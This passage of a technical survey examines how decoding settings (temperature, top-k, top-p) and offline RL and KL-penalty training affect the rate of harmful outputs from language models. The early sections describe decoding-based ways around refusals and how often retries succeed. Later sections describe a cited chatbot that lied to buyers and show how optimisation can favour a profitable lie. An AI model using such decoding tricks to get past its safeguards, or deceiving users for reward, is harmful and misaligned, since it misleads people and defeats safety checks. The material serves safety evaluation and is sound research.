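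Garbled text used to provide some accidental protection, because nobody can follow incoherent instructions. With its default top-p of 0.9, Llama-3.1-8B produced degenerate text in 70.5% of answers at τ = 1.5 and in 99.97% at τ = 2. Howard and colleagues had to switch this model to a newer truncation rule to get coherent answers. Better truncation rules make high temperatures usable, including for getting around refusals.

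The proposed remedy is to decode greedily first. If the opening matches a list of known refusal openings, the program returns the greedy refusal. Otherwise it discards the opening and samples from the prompt at the chosen temperature. This raised the average share of preserved refusals at τ = 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%, and cut the share of prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten responses to between 1.5% and 11.9%. It works because a model's refusal is largely determined before it generates the first word. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state at the end of the prompt predicted the greedy refusal almost perfectly.

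The gate still missed between 2.5% and 20.3% of the greedy refusals, depending on the model, mostly because those refusals opened with wording that wasn't on the list. Howard and colleagues state that their results are empirical and don't amount to a formal guarantee, and that the method adds no protection where the greedy answer is itself harmful. The two-answer table shows the same limit at low temperatures.

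### Why averages hardly move

The average rate of harmful answers changes little between temperatures of 0 and 1, where most services probably operate. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds for each. A judge model sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. The share of requests for which the outcome varied across the five seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, but full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%.

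*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale, in about 322,000 responses from nine models in six families, tested at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and three levels of numerical precision. Average attack success, the usual measure of how often harmful requests work, changed only modestly with temperature. But the decisions of the more vulnerable models became much less stable, and the instability measure, DFR, reached 53.0% at temperature 1.

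The study's other variable was quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Compressing the weights to 4 bits left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models, but raised it from 18.5% to 36.0% in the weakest, SmolLM3-3B. The combined effect of high temperature and compression was mostly no larger than the sum of their separate effects.

Larsen suggests that compliance may have fallen at temperature 1 because the answers were less coherent. The formula offers another explanation. Suppose ten prompts each have two possible answers, and the unsafe one has a probability of 1% for nine of the prompts and 60% for the tenth. Under greedy decoding (τ = 0), the tenth prompt always gets the unsafe answer, so the average risk is 10%. The average is 6.9% at both τ = 0.5 and τ = 1, and 13.7% at τ = 2. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers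 the risk on the worst prompt and raises it on the other nine. The average doesn't show these separate changes, and it can stay flat while nine prompts go from perfectly safe to slightly unsafe.

That matters because a user can ask again. Larsen found 454 pairs of a prompt and a model in which at least one of the 20 answers complied in full. For half of these pairs, an attacker would need two attempts or fewer on average to get such an answer. This figure excludes prompts whose failures are too rare to appear in 20 answers, so it describes the cases that are easy for an attacker. It also combines very different kinds of harm. For Llama-3.1-8B, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with 89% below Larsen's stability threshold, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

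Temperature 0 is less deterministic than its definition implies. Llama-3.1-8B gave identical text across all five greedy runs for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B for only 17.6%. Larsen attributes this to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processors, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. Some of the apparent disagreement between runs also came from the judge, which sometimes labeled identical answers differently.

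### Top-k and top-p under attack

A model can look much safer under one truncation rule than under another. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, searched for harmful answers that a model could produce under given decoding settings. For Llama-3.1-8B at its default settings (top-p 0.9, temperature 0.6), they found a harmful answer for 24.2% of 128 harmful prompts. With top-k, the figure exceeded 90% at each k tested (5, 10 and 20). Their explanation is that top-p can remove nearly everything but a strong refusal, while top-k always leaves alternatives.

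These are percentages of prompts for which a search succeeded, and users would get harmful answers far less often. The search accepted any harmful answer at least one ten-thousandth as likely as a typical answer of the same length. Lin and colleagues say such an answer may appear once in 10,000 generations, but the particular text found can be much rarer, because even a typical long answer has a minute likelihood. However, the search often ran out of time. For Llama-3.1-8B at default settings, it found a harmful answer for 31 prompts, timed out on 89 and finished without finding one for only 8. The 24.2% is therefore a minimum for this likelihood threshold, and the gap between the two rules may partly reflect how quickly the search succeeds under each.

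The most worrying result is that for 30 of the 128 prompts, the search failed under the default settings but succeeded under every other configuration tried. Lin and colleagues take this as support for Huang and colleagues' hypothesis that safety training overfits to the default decoding settings. The evidence fits that hypothesis, but the default's top-p cutoff could also produce the pattern without overfitting, by removing the tokens that begin the harmful answers.

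Greedy tests miss many harmful answers for a similar reason. Lin and colleagues tested prompts that an automated attack had optimised against Llama 3.1. Greedy decoding produced a harmful answer for 25% of them, while the search found one for 39%. For another attack on Qwen 3, the figures were 13% and 47%. Some training methods give better protection. On a model trained to resist disturbances of its internal activations, the search found no harmful answers under default settings and found them for only 2.3% of prompts with top-k at 5.

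### What a run of clean samples proves

Testers who sample answers instead of searching for them can work out exactly how much a clean result is worth. If the true probability of a harmful answer is p, the chance that N independent samples are all harmless is (1 − p)^N. A value of p is incompatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, if this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ ln 20 / N ≈ 3/N.

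By the rule of three, the risk could still be 0.3% after 1,000 clean samples and 0.03% after 10,000. Lowering that bound to 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ takes about 940 million clean answers to the same prompt. A clean run of n samples can't certify that the rate is much below 1/n, because the run would usually be clean even at a rate of 1/(3n).

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to runs with some failures. If x of N samples are harmful, the upper limit is the harm rate at which the probability of x or fewer harmful samples is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which the probability of x or more is 2.5%. Four harmful answers in 1,000 give an interval from 0.11% to 1.02%. With none in 1,000, the interval runs from 0 to 0.37%. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the 0.3% from the rule of three because only half of the interval's 5% error applies to that limit.

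These results apply to one setting at a time. In the two-answer case, a risk of 0.03% at τ = 1 becomes 1.7% at τ = 2, so 10,000 samples with no unsafe answers at the lower temperature don't rule out many failures at the higher one. A company that tests five settings separately at 95% confidence can be only 75% confident that all five limits hold. To be 95% confident in all of them, it has to test each at 99%, which raises each limit from 3/N to 4.6/N.

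Nazeri and colleagues give an example with one prompt and one model. At temperature 0.7, none of the samples were harmful, so the interval's lower limit stayed at zero. At temperature 1.0, four samples were harmful, and the interval jumped each time one appeared. The formula predicts a difference in this direction for a rare answer, but the example is weak evidence. If the two runs were the same size and had equal rates of harmful answers, all four harmful samples would still fall in the temperature 1.0 run one time in 16.

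### Lower bounds without sampling error

Nazeri and colleagues also have a method that gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer with no confidence level attached. It searches the tree of possible answers, in which every path has a known probability, and adds up the probabilities of the different harmful answers it finds. Provided the oracle labels the answers correctly, this sum cannot exceed the total probability of all harmful answers, however many the search misses.

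To find harmful paths quickly, the search uses a direction in the tested model's internal activations that is associated with harm. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, all taken from a model without restrictions. The search scores each partial answer by its probability and by how closely its activations line up with this direction, then extends the one with the best score by its K most probable next tokens. When the oracle labels a partial answer harmful, the search adds that answer's probability to the total and stops extending it. In the second half of its budget, the search completes promising branches with the most probable token at each step.

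In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, with K set to 10 and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer at any temperature.

| Temperature | Lower bound from the search | Upper limit from plain sampling (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.8% |
| 0.4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.7% |
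| 0.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9% |
| 1.0 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |

At temperature 1.0, the lower bound is about 130 times the target of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, so the model misses that target on this prompt. A run of samples with no unsafe answers could not have shown this. At 0.4, the bound is below the target, so it doesn't establish whether the model meets it. The column doesn't prove that lower temperatures are safer here, because a smaller lower bound doesn't imply a smaller risk. The bound also falls between 0.8 and 1.0.

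The gap between the two columns is very large, and other experiments suggest that the true value can be close to the higher figure. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for ways to rob a bank, at temperature 1.0 and K = 10, 8.6% of plain samples were harmful, with a lower limit of 2.4%. The search produced a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁹. For a request about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, with K = 20, sampling gave a lower limit of 2.7% and the search gave 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The search is useful when harmful answers are too rare to sample. When they are common, a few dozen samples give a much better bound, because harmful answers are spread over many phrasings and the search finds only a few.

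Most of these tests used a list of words as the oracle. The list for the bank robbery test included "gun" and "fire", so a refusal that mentioned a gun would have counted as harmful. The search also gives only lower bounds, so it can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

### Who chooses the settings

On some commercial services, users no longer control the temperature. Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025 state that Claude Opus 4.1 accepts a value for temperature or top-p but not both, and Anthropic applied the same restriction to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The later Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k altogether, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many developers' models. OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7.

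A fixed setting prevents the simplest attack in this section, though a user can still send the same request many times. It also makes a guarantee easier to state, because each prompt has only one served distribution q to bound. But outside testers can't compare settings, and they don't know which temperature their samples come from unless the company publishes the values it uses.

Open-weight models come with suggested decoding settings in a configuration file, and these vary between models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a safety comparison of such models, used the suggested settings throughout: a temperature of 0.6 for one version of Qwen3-Next-80B, 0.7 for another and 1.1 for Seed-OSS-36B. Such comparisons measure each model as its developer recommends running it, but anyone who runs the weights can change the settings. A bound computed at the suggested temperature therefore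 covers only users who keep that temperature, and an attacker can try every setting and use whichever one produces unsafe answers.

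## Estimating the value of outputs the data never contained

Truncation and temperature can't favour a harmless answer over a harmful one to which the model assigns the same probability. One remedy is to learn to estimate how good each output is, and to favour outputs with high estimates. These estimates are learned from data, such as logged conversations with user ratings, and can be badly wrong for outputs unlike any in the data. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have studied this problem closely, and several of their solutions are again filters and penalties based on likelihood.

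Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability, to collect as much reward as possible. For a language model, the state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the policy is the next-token distribution. The reward might be a user's rating at the end of the answer. An online learner tries actions and observes the rewards. An offline learner has only a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states, generated by another policy called the behaviour policy, π_b.

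Many methods learn a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. They do so with the Bellman update, which moves each estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

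### How the maximum selects errors

Suppose a shop has logs of its customer service chats, each with a rating from 1 to 10. In 1,000 of them, the answer begins "Your refund will arrive". A neural network trained on the logs estimates the value of each possible next word:

| Next word | Share of the data | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| within | 60% | 6 | 6 |
| on | 30% | 7 | 7 |
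| soon | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| today | 0% | 9 | 1 |

Customers give higher ratings when the refund comes sooner, so the network extrapolates to a 9 for "today". But the shop never pays refunds on the same day, and a customer who received this promise would give it a 1.

The maximum over the four words is 9. With γ = 1 and no reward before the end of the answer, the Bellman update therefore gives "arrive" a value of 9 after "Your refund will", when the correct value is 7. The next round of updates passes the 9 back to "will", and later rounds pass it back to the first word. The resulting policy steers conversations towards this sentence and then promises a refund today. An online learner would make the promise, receive a reward of 1 and correct the estimate. The offline dataset has no record containing the promise, so offline training leaves the estimate at 9.

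Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and traced it to three causes. The data may lack an action, or contain too few examples to show what usually follows it. Training also weights each action by its frequency in the data, so the estimate can be poor for an action that is rare there but common under the new policy.

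These errors can cause overestimation even if they average zero. Suppose 50,000 tokens have the same true value and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is then about 4.2 too high on average. If new errors of this size enter at each of 100 steps, and γ = 1, the estimate for the first token ends up about 420 too high.

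Restricting the choice to 20 tokens discards 99.96% of the vocabulary but only lowers the overestimate per step to about 1.9, because the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of candidates. The larger benefit comes from keeping tokens that are common in the data, since their estimates have smaller errors. If the errors of the 20 tokens have a standard deviation of 0.1, the overestimate is only 0.19. Real errors are also correlated, and an error that all tokens share doesn't affect which one has the highest estimate.

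Fujimoto, Meger and Precup demonstrated the problem on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. In one experiment, two copies of the same algorithm learned at the same time from the same data, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. In another experiment, the algorithm learned from a record of an expert controlling the robot for a million time steps. It soon began to choose actions that the expert never took, because their estimated values were higher, and it failed to learn the task.

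### Allowing only likely actions

Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), restricts the learner to actions that the behaviour policy might have taken. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give a simple version for discrete actions such as tokens. A model G learns to imitate the data, so that G(a | s) approximates π_b(a | s). An action is allowed only if

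G(a | s) / max G(a′ | s) > c,

where c is a fixed fraction. This is the min-p rule applied to G. The policy takes the allowed action with the highest value, and the maximum in the Bellman update runs over allowed actions only. At c = 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and at c = 1 it is pure imitation.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues set c to 0.3, much stricter than the usual min-p settings. In the refund example the cutoff is 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18, so only "within" and "on" remain. The policy chooses "on", and the update passes back the correct value of 7.

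Fujimoto, Meger and Precup analyse an idealised BCQ that stores a separate value for every state and action and allows exactly the actions in the data. They prove that if each action has only one possible outcome, this version converges to the best policy that stays within the data, and that this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state.

Generating text meets the condition on outcomes within a single answer, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. But each state is the whole text so far, so a policy that stays within the data can only repeat a recorded answer word for word. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the policy picks the best recorded answer to a recorded prompt. Anything beyond that depends on how well G and Q generalise to new text, which the theorem doesn't cover.

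### Penalising values outside the data

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available but lowers the values of those the data don't support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training loss. Let μ be the policy under evaluation. The loss to minimise is

α × (average Q over actions from μ − average Q over actions in the data) + ½ × (Q − target)².

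The first term lowers the values of actions that μ favours and raises those of actions in the data. The second is the ordinary Bellman error. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the Bellman error anchors the values of recorded actions, so the first term mostly lowers the values of unrecorded ones.

If the learner stores each value separately, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

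Q(s, a) = target − α × (μ(a | s) / π_b(a | s) − 1).

The penalty therefore depends on the likelihood ratio between the new policy and the behaviour policy. Suppose "today" made up 1% of the data and a few lucky ratings gave it a target of 9. If the new policy chooses it half the time and α is 0.1, its value falls by 0.1 × (50 − 1) = 4.9, to 4.1, which is below the 7 for "on". An action that both policies choose equally often keeps its value.

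Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so estimates for single actions can still be too high. The required α shrinks as the number of visits to each state grows. In text, almost every state beyond the first few words occurs only once, so the theorem would require a large α. Its basic version also assumes that the data contain every action at least once in each recorded state, which is impossible in practice with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

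In practice, people tune α. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it often lies between 1 and 10, and some implementations adjust it automatically during training.

### Learning from recorded actions only

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids asking for the value of an unseen action at all. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum in the Bellman update with a separate estimate V(s) of how good a state is:

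Q(s, a) ← r + γ × V(s′).

V is fitted only to the values of recorded actions, using an asymmetric squared error. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is w × u² if u is positive and (1 − w) × u² if it is negative. The number that minimises this loss is the w-expectile, which equals the mean at w = 0.5 and approaches the highest recorded value as w approaches 1.

In the refund example, the recorded values are 6, 7 and 5, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. V is 6.2 at w = 0.5, 6.4 at 0.7, 6.8 at 0.9 and 6.97 at 0.99. The calculation never uses the false 9 for "today". Kostrikov and colleagues prove that in the ideal case V can't exceed the true value of the best action the data support.

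The policy then learns by imitating recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β × (Q − V)), so better actions count for more. At β = 0, this is plain imitation.

A w close to 1 brings back part of the original problem, because the estimated values of recorded actions are noisy too, and a high expectile favours those that noise has pushed up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded actions and limiting this noise. In the tests in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high w cut IQL's total return by 16.2%.

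Most long prefixes in a text dataset have only one recorded next token, and the expectile of a single value is that value. For IQL to improve on the logged answers, the network has to treat the tokens that follow similar prefixes as alternatives to one another. Kostrikov and colleagues present this generalisation as a strength of the method, but errors about unfamiliar text can still enter through the similarities the network has learned.

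### Acting on a lower bound

The most direct remedy is to subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, note that this reverses a standard technique in online learning, which adds a bonus to uncertain actions to encourage the learner to try them. Researchers call the reversed rule pessimism and also apply it to imitation and to choosing among sampled answers.

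Suppose Γ(a) is a margin large enough that the estimate Q̂(a) is within Γ(a) of the true value Q(a) for every action. A pessimistic learner chooses the action â with the highest lower bound, Q̂(a) − Γ(a). For any other action a,

Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ Q̂(a) − Γ(a) ≥ Q(a) − 2Γ(a).

The first and last steps use the margin, and the middle one holds because â has the highest lower bound. The learner therefore loses at most 2Γ(a) compared with any action a. If a is the best action, this bound depends only on how well the data cover that action. Overestimating other actions doesn't weaken the bound, however many there are or however large the errors, provided that each action's margin is at least as large as the error in its estimate.

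With a margin of 10/√n, where n is the number of times a word occurs in the data, the lower bounds in the refund example are 5.6 for "within", 6.4 for "on" and 4.0 for "soon". The word "today" never occurs in the data, so its lower bound is the worst possible rating, 1. The learner chooses "on" because it has the highest lower bound.

For decisions over many steps, Jin, Yang and Wang prove that the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path the best policy would take. They also show that no method can do substantially better in the worst case for linear problems, in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features.

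The result makes coverage the central condition. Coverage is how well the data represent the states and actions that a better policy would choose. The theory review *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the best achievable error, up to constants, when the behaviour policy reaches every state and action with probability at least d:

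√(H³ / (n × d)),

where H is the number of steps and n the number of recorded episodes. Take an answer of 100 tokens with a reward of up to 1 per token. If d is one in a million, an error of 1 out of a possible 100 requires about a trillion recorded answers. For text, d would be far smaller than that. The formula treats every state as unrelated to the others, and practical methods need less data because they generalise between states. But then the margin Γ has to account for errors of generalisation, and nobody knows how to calculate such a margin reliably for a large neural network.

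### From robots to dialogue

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the probability filter to language in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). Their version of BCQ uses a pretrained language model for G instead of a model fitted only to the rated conversations. They argue that the pretrained model estimates the probability of a reply better when the rated dataset is small. That is true of general fluency, but using the pretrained model weakens the protection against extrapolation error, because a reply can be common on the internet and absent from the rated conversations. Such a reply passes the filter even though its estimated value is a guess.

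In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) built a chatbot that sells second-hand goods. GPT-2, fine-tuned on recorded negotiations, generates five replies, and the program samples five prices. A learned Q-function scores the 25 combinations, and the program picks one at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. The reward is ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, with a penalty of 20 if the negotiation ends in a rejection.

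In simulated negotiations with five different buyer programs, the fine-tuned language model alone reached a deal 32.9% of the time and earned an average of 21% of the list price. Adding the Q-function raised these figures to 81.9% and 65%, and adding a CQL penalty as well raised them to 88.7% and 67%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the choice of penalty matters much less than combining a language model's proposals with learned values. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because taking the maximum over five plausible replies limits extreme errors.

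Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), by Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, works on single tokens. It learns Q and V for each token as IQL does, and separately fine-tunes a language model to imitate the data. During generation, it multiplies the imitation model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the values and then rescales them to add up to 1:

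π(a | h) ∝ π_b(a | h) × exp(β × (Q(h, a) − V(h))),

where h is the text so far and π_b now stands for the imitation model. A token that is one unit better than another gains a factor of e^β over it. A token that the imitation model considers impossible stays impossible whatever its value.

But language models give nearly every token some probability, and Snell and colleagues found that this simple version can perform poorly. Extremely unlikely tokens have unreliable value estimates, and the exponential magnifies the errors. Suppose the unlikely tokens together hold 2% of the probability, their value estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other estimates are exact. If all true values are equal, the formula raises the unlikely tokens' share to about 13% at β = 2 and to more than half at β = 3.

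Two repairs worked. The first reduces the probability of unlikely tokens, with top-p or a lower temperature, before applying the values. The second, which Snell and colleagues prefer because it needs less tuning, adds a small CQL penalty during training. For tokens, this penalty is the ordinary loss for training a language model, with the values in place of the model's scores. It raises the value of the token that appears in the data and lowers the values of all the others. Likelihood therefore limits the method both in the values and in the formula for generation.

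Snell and colleagues tested ILQL with the smallest GPT-2 model. In one task, a program asks questions about a hidden image and loses points until its dialogue identifies the image. When they added a penalty for questions that get a yes or no answer, the imitation model scored −10.85, imitating only the best dialogues scored −7.48, and ILQL scored −5.57. A simpler method, which estimates values under the behaviour policy without repeated maximisation, scored −5.91. Most of ILQL's gain over imitation in this task therefore didn't require repeated maximisation, the step that spreads errors.

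In a second task, they trained models on 4 million Reddit comments to write replies that an automatic filter would not flag as toxic. The filter scored a harmless comment 0, a moderately toxic one −5 and a toxic one −10. ILQL's replies averaged 0.0, even though it had also learned from the toxic comments. Training only on harmless comments gave an average of −0.74, so the filter flagged between 7% and 15% of those replies. The same filter supplied both the reward and the test score, so the result depends on the filter's judgment of toxicity.

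### Later work

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2024) use short phrases instead of tokens as actions. A language model proposes a few phrases, such as "go to a room" in a text-based game, and both the maximum and the CQL penalty are computed over only these phrases. They report that this cut the number of samples needed in offline learning by more than 90%. The games had fewer than a hundred possible actions, so the result doesn't show that the method works for free-form answers.

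They also prove that when the model proposes many phrases and the program samples among them according to exp(Q/α), the result approaches a policy proportional to

p(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/α),

with p the language model. This has the same form as ILQL's formula for generation. It is also the policy that maximises the average value minus α times the KL divergence from the language model. Sampling with values and training with a divergence penalty therefore aim at the same distribution.

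CQL and IQL were still standard baselines in 2026. *SMAC* (de Lara and Shkurti, 2026) used them in simulated robot control to study offline policies that continue to learn online. Performance often fell sharply at first, even when there was enough offline data to learn an optimal policy. The paper's alternative shapes the values so that they slope back towards recorded actions, and it avoided the initial drop in all six tasks. Tokens are discrete, so values over them have no such slope and the technique doesn't carry over directly to language. The drop still suggests that values learned under a pessimistic rule may not stay reliable if training continues under a different one.

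### A high reward is not the same as safety

In theory, offline reinforcement learning achieves a total reward close to that of the best policy the data cover. If the reward doesn't measure harm, that policy may well be harmful. Snell and colleagues also trained ILQL to write Reddit comments that get upvotes. It scored 9.83 out of 10 for upvotes and −5.00 for toxicity, so the comments were moderately toxic on average. The version trained to avoid toxicity scored 9.07 for predicted upvotes. Comments could therefore be both popular and harmless, but rewarding popularity alone didn't produce them.

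The sales chatbot has the same problem. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that its reward does not encourage truthfulness. In one of their sample conversations, it told a buyer that a phone came with a charger and was only a month old, although the advertisement mentioned neither.

Optimisation can make this worse than imitation. Suppose 40% of sellers in the data answer a question about damage with "It has a few scratches" and 5% with "It's like new", which is false but leads to higher prices. An imitation model lies 5% of the time. BCQ with c = 0.1 allows any answer with a probability above 4%, so it always chooses the lie for its higher price. At c = 0.3 the cutoff is 12%, which removes the lie. Like min-p, the filter improves safety only when harmful actions are rare compared with the most common action.

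A reward that subtracts points for harm would close this gap to the extent that the harm labels are accurate. Pessimism then helps safety, because it assigns a low value to an answer whose harmfulness is unknown.

The alternative is to use only safe data, which would be enough for the strictest version of BCQ because it can only repeat recorded answers to recorded prompts. But practical methods combine parts of different records, so they can produce unsafe outputs from safe data. For example, a medical dataset may correctly say of vitamin tablets that patients can stop taking them without asking a doctor. If the network treats a prompt about heart tablets as similar, the same words become dangerous advice, even though each word is likely and has a high estimated value.

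Unfamiliar prompts are a further weakness. Kumar and colleagues point out that CQL never evaluates unrecorded states during training, but the finished policy may encounter them in use. A jailbreak prompt is one example. BCQ's filter compares each action with the most likely one, which always passes, so the policy always produces an output, even when G has no relevant data. To abstain, the filter would need a separate test for unfamiliar prompts.

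### Safe actions that the data lack

The opposite error is to reject a good action because it isn't in the data. If the shop starts paying refunds on the same day, "today" becomes both true and the best answer. BCQ still removes it, and a pessimistic learner still values it at 1. More computation doesn't help, because the old logs contain no evidence about whether "today" is a good answer.

This drawback shows up in experiments. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues trained several methods on nine Atari games, using 10 million moves by one partly trained program that sometimes moved at random. BCQ beat all the other offline methods in every game. But in most games it only matched the program that produced the data, with the random moves removed. They describe this as closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning. Such imitation may be good enough for safety if the recorded policy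 is safe and its rare mistakes are the main concern.

CQL can also be too cautious. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, without approximation error, CQL underestimates a policy's value by an amount that grows with the policy's chi-squared divergence from the behaviour policy. This divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the likelihood ratio minus 1. In two robot tasks with a mix of expert and random data, CQL did worse as the random share increased. With more random data, a good policy differs more from the average behaviour in the data, so it incurs a larger penalty.

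For language models, the missing action may be a refusal. Suppose a company collects its data from an assistant that answered every question, including dangerous ones, and users rated the answers for helpfulness. The data contain no refusals, so BCQ's cutoff excludes "Sorry" as the first word of a reply to a dangerous question. CQL lowers its value, IQL never learns from it, and a pessimistic learner assigns it the worst possible rating. All four methods select a harmful answer with good ratings over a refusal, and the guarantee still holds because the data cover no policy that refuses. The company can fix this by adding refusals with suitable rewards to the data, but only for the kinds of danger it anticipates.

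## Penalties for departing from a reference model

Offline learners deal with untrustworthy value estimates by lowering them or by discarding rare actions. Developers of language models usually leave the estimates alone and charge the model for moving away from familiar text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers and a reward model r learns to predict their preferences. Further training then adjusts the served distribution q to maximise

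average of r(y) under q − β × KL(q ‖ p).

The reference model p is usually the model before this training. The KL divergence is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) under q, and β is the penalty per nat of divergence. The reward model always has some error. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), the penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from this error by keeping q's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

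### The best policy under a KL penalty

The objective has an exact solution. Let

q\*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(q\*(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ q\*).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when q equals q\*.

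The exponential makes this solution very sensitive to mistakes in r. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly scores it above all other answers, which have equal scores. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry scale, on which a lead of 1 point means that raters should prefer the answer 73% of the time. At β = 0.05 the result depends on the lead as follows:

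| Mistaken lead | Predicted share of raters who prefer it | Probability under q\* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.002% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 33% |
| 1.2 | 77% | 96% |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, treat 0.05 as a standard value of β for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains q without a separate reward model. It treats β ln(q(y)/p(y)) as the reward of an answer y and trains q to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher reward. The formula for q\* justifies this expression for the reward up to a constant.

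Huang and colleagues show how such a mistake can arise in an example with four possible answers. The first has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. The second and third are rare, each with a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One of these two has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner must infer which from the data. The fourth answer has a reward of 0. With n = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the learner has to guess. If it assigns the reward of 1 to the wrong rare answer, q\* at β = 0.05 gives that answer a probability of 96%, up from 0.05% under the reference model. A larger β would prevent this but also weaken the effect of correct rewards. In a more elaborate example, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO does badly at every β.

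The damage also occurs in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. It found consistent overoptimisation across different KL budgets, with answers getting worse as training continued.

### What a budget permits for a rare event

Some developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which turns the penalty into a budget K. To see what this means for an unsafe set U, sort all outputs into unsafe and safe. Merging outputs into groups never increases a KL divergence, so

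q(U) × ln(q(U)/p(U)) + (1 − q(U)) × ln((1 − q(U))/(1 − p(U))) ≤ K.

For p(U) = 10⁻⁹ and K = 10 nats, this inequality allows any q(U) up to about 0.52. A model can reach this limit by multiplying the reference probabilities of all unsafe outputs by one factor and those of all safe outputs by another. Each unsafe output then has a log-ratio of about 20 nats, but the average is 10 nats because only about half the outputs are unsafe.

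Smaller increases in q(U) require very little divergence. Raising it from one in a billion to 1% takes only 0.15 nats. Guaranteeing the earlier target of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ through the divergence alone would require a limit of about 1.5 billionths of a nat.

A ratio cap does much better because it limits every output separately. With M = e¹⁰, or about 22,000, q(U) is at most 0.00002. The chi-squared divergence, the average likelihood ratio under q minus 1, lies between the two. Written out as a sum,

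1 + χ² = Σ q(y)²/p(y).

Write each q(y) in U as the product of q(y)/√p(y) and √p(y). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

q(U) ≤ √(Σ q(y)²/p(y)) × √(Σ p(y)) ≤ √((1 + χ²) × p(U)),

where the sums in the middle run over U.

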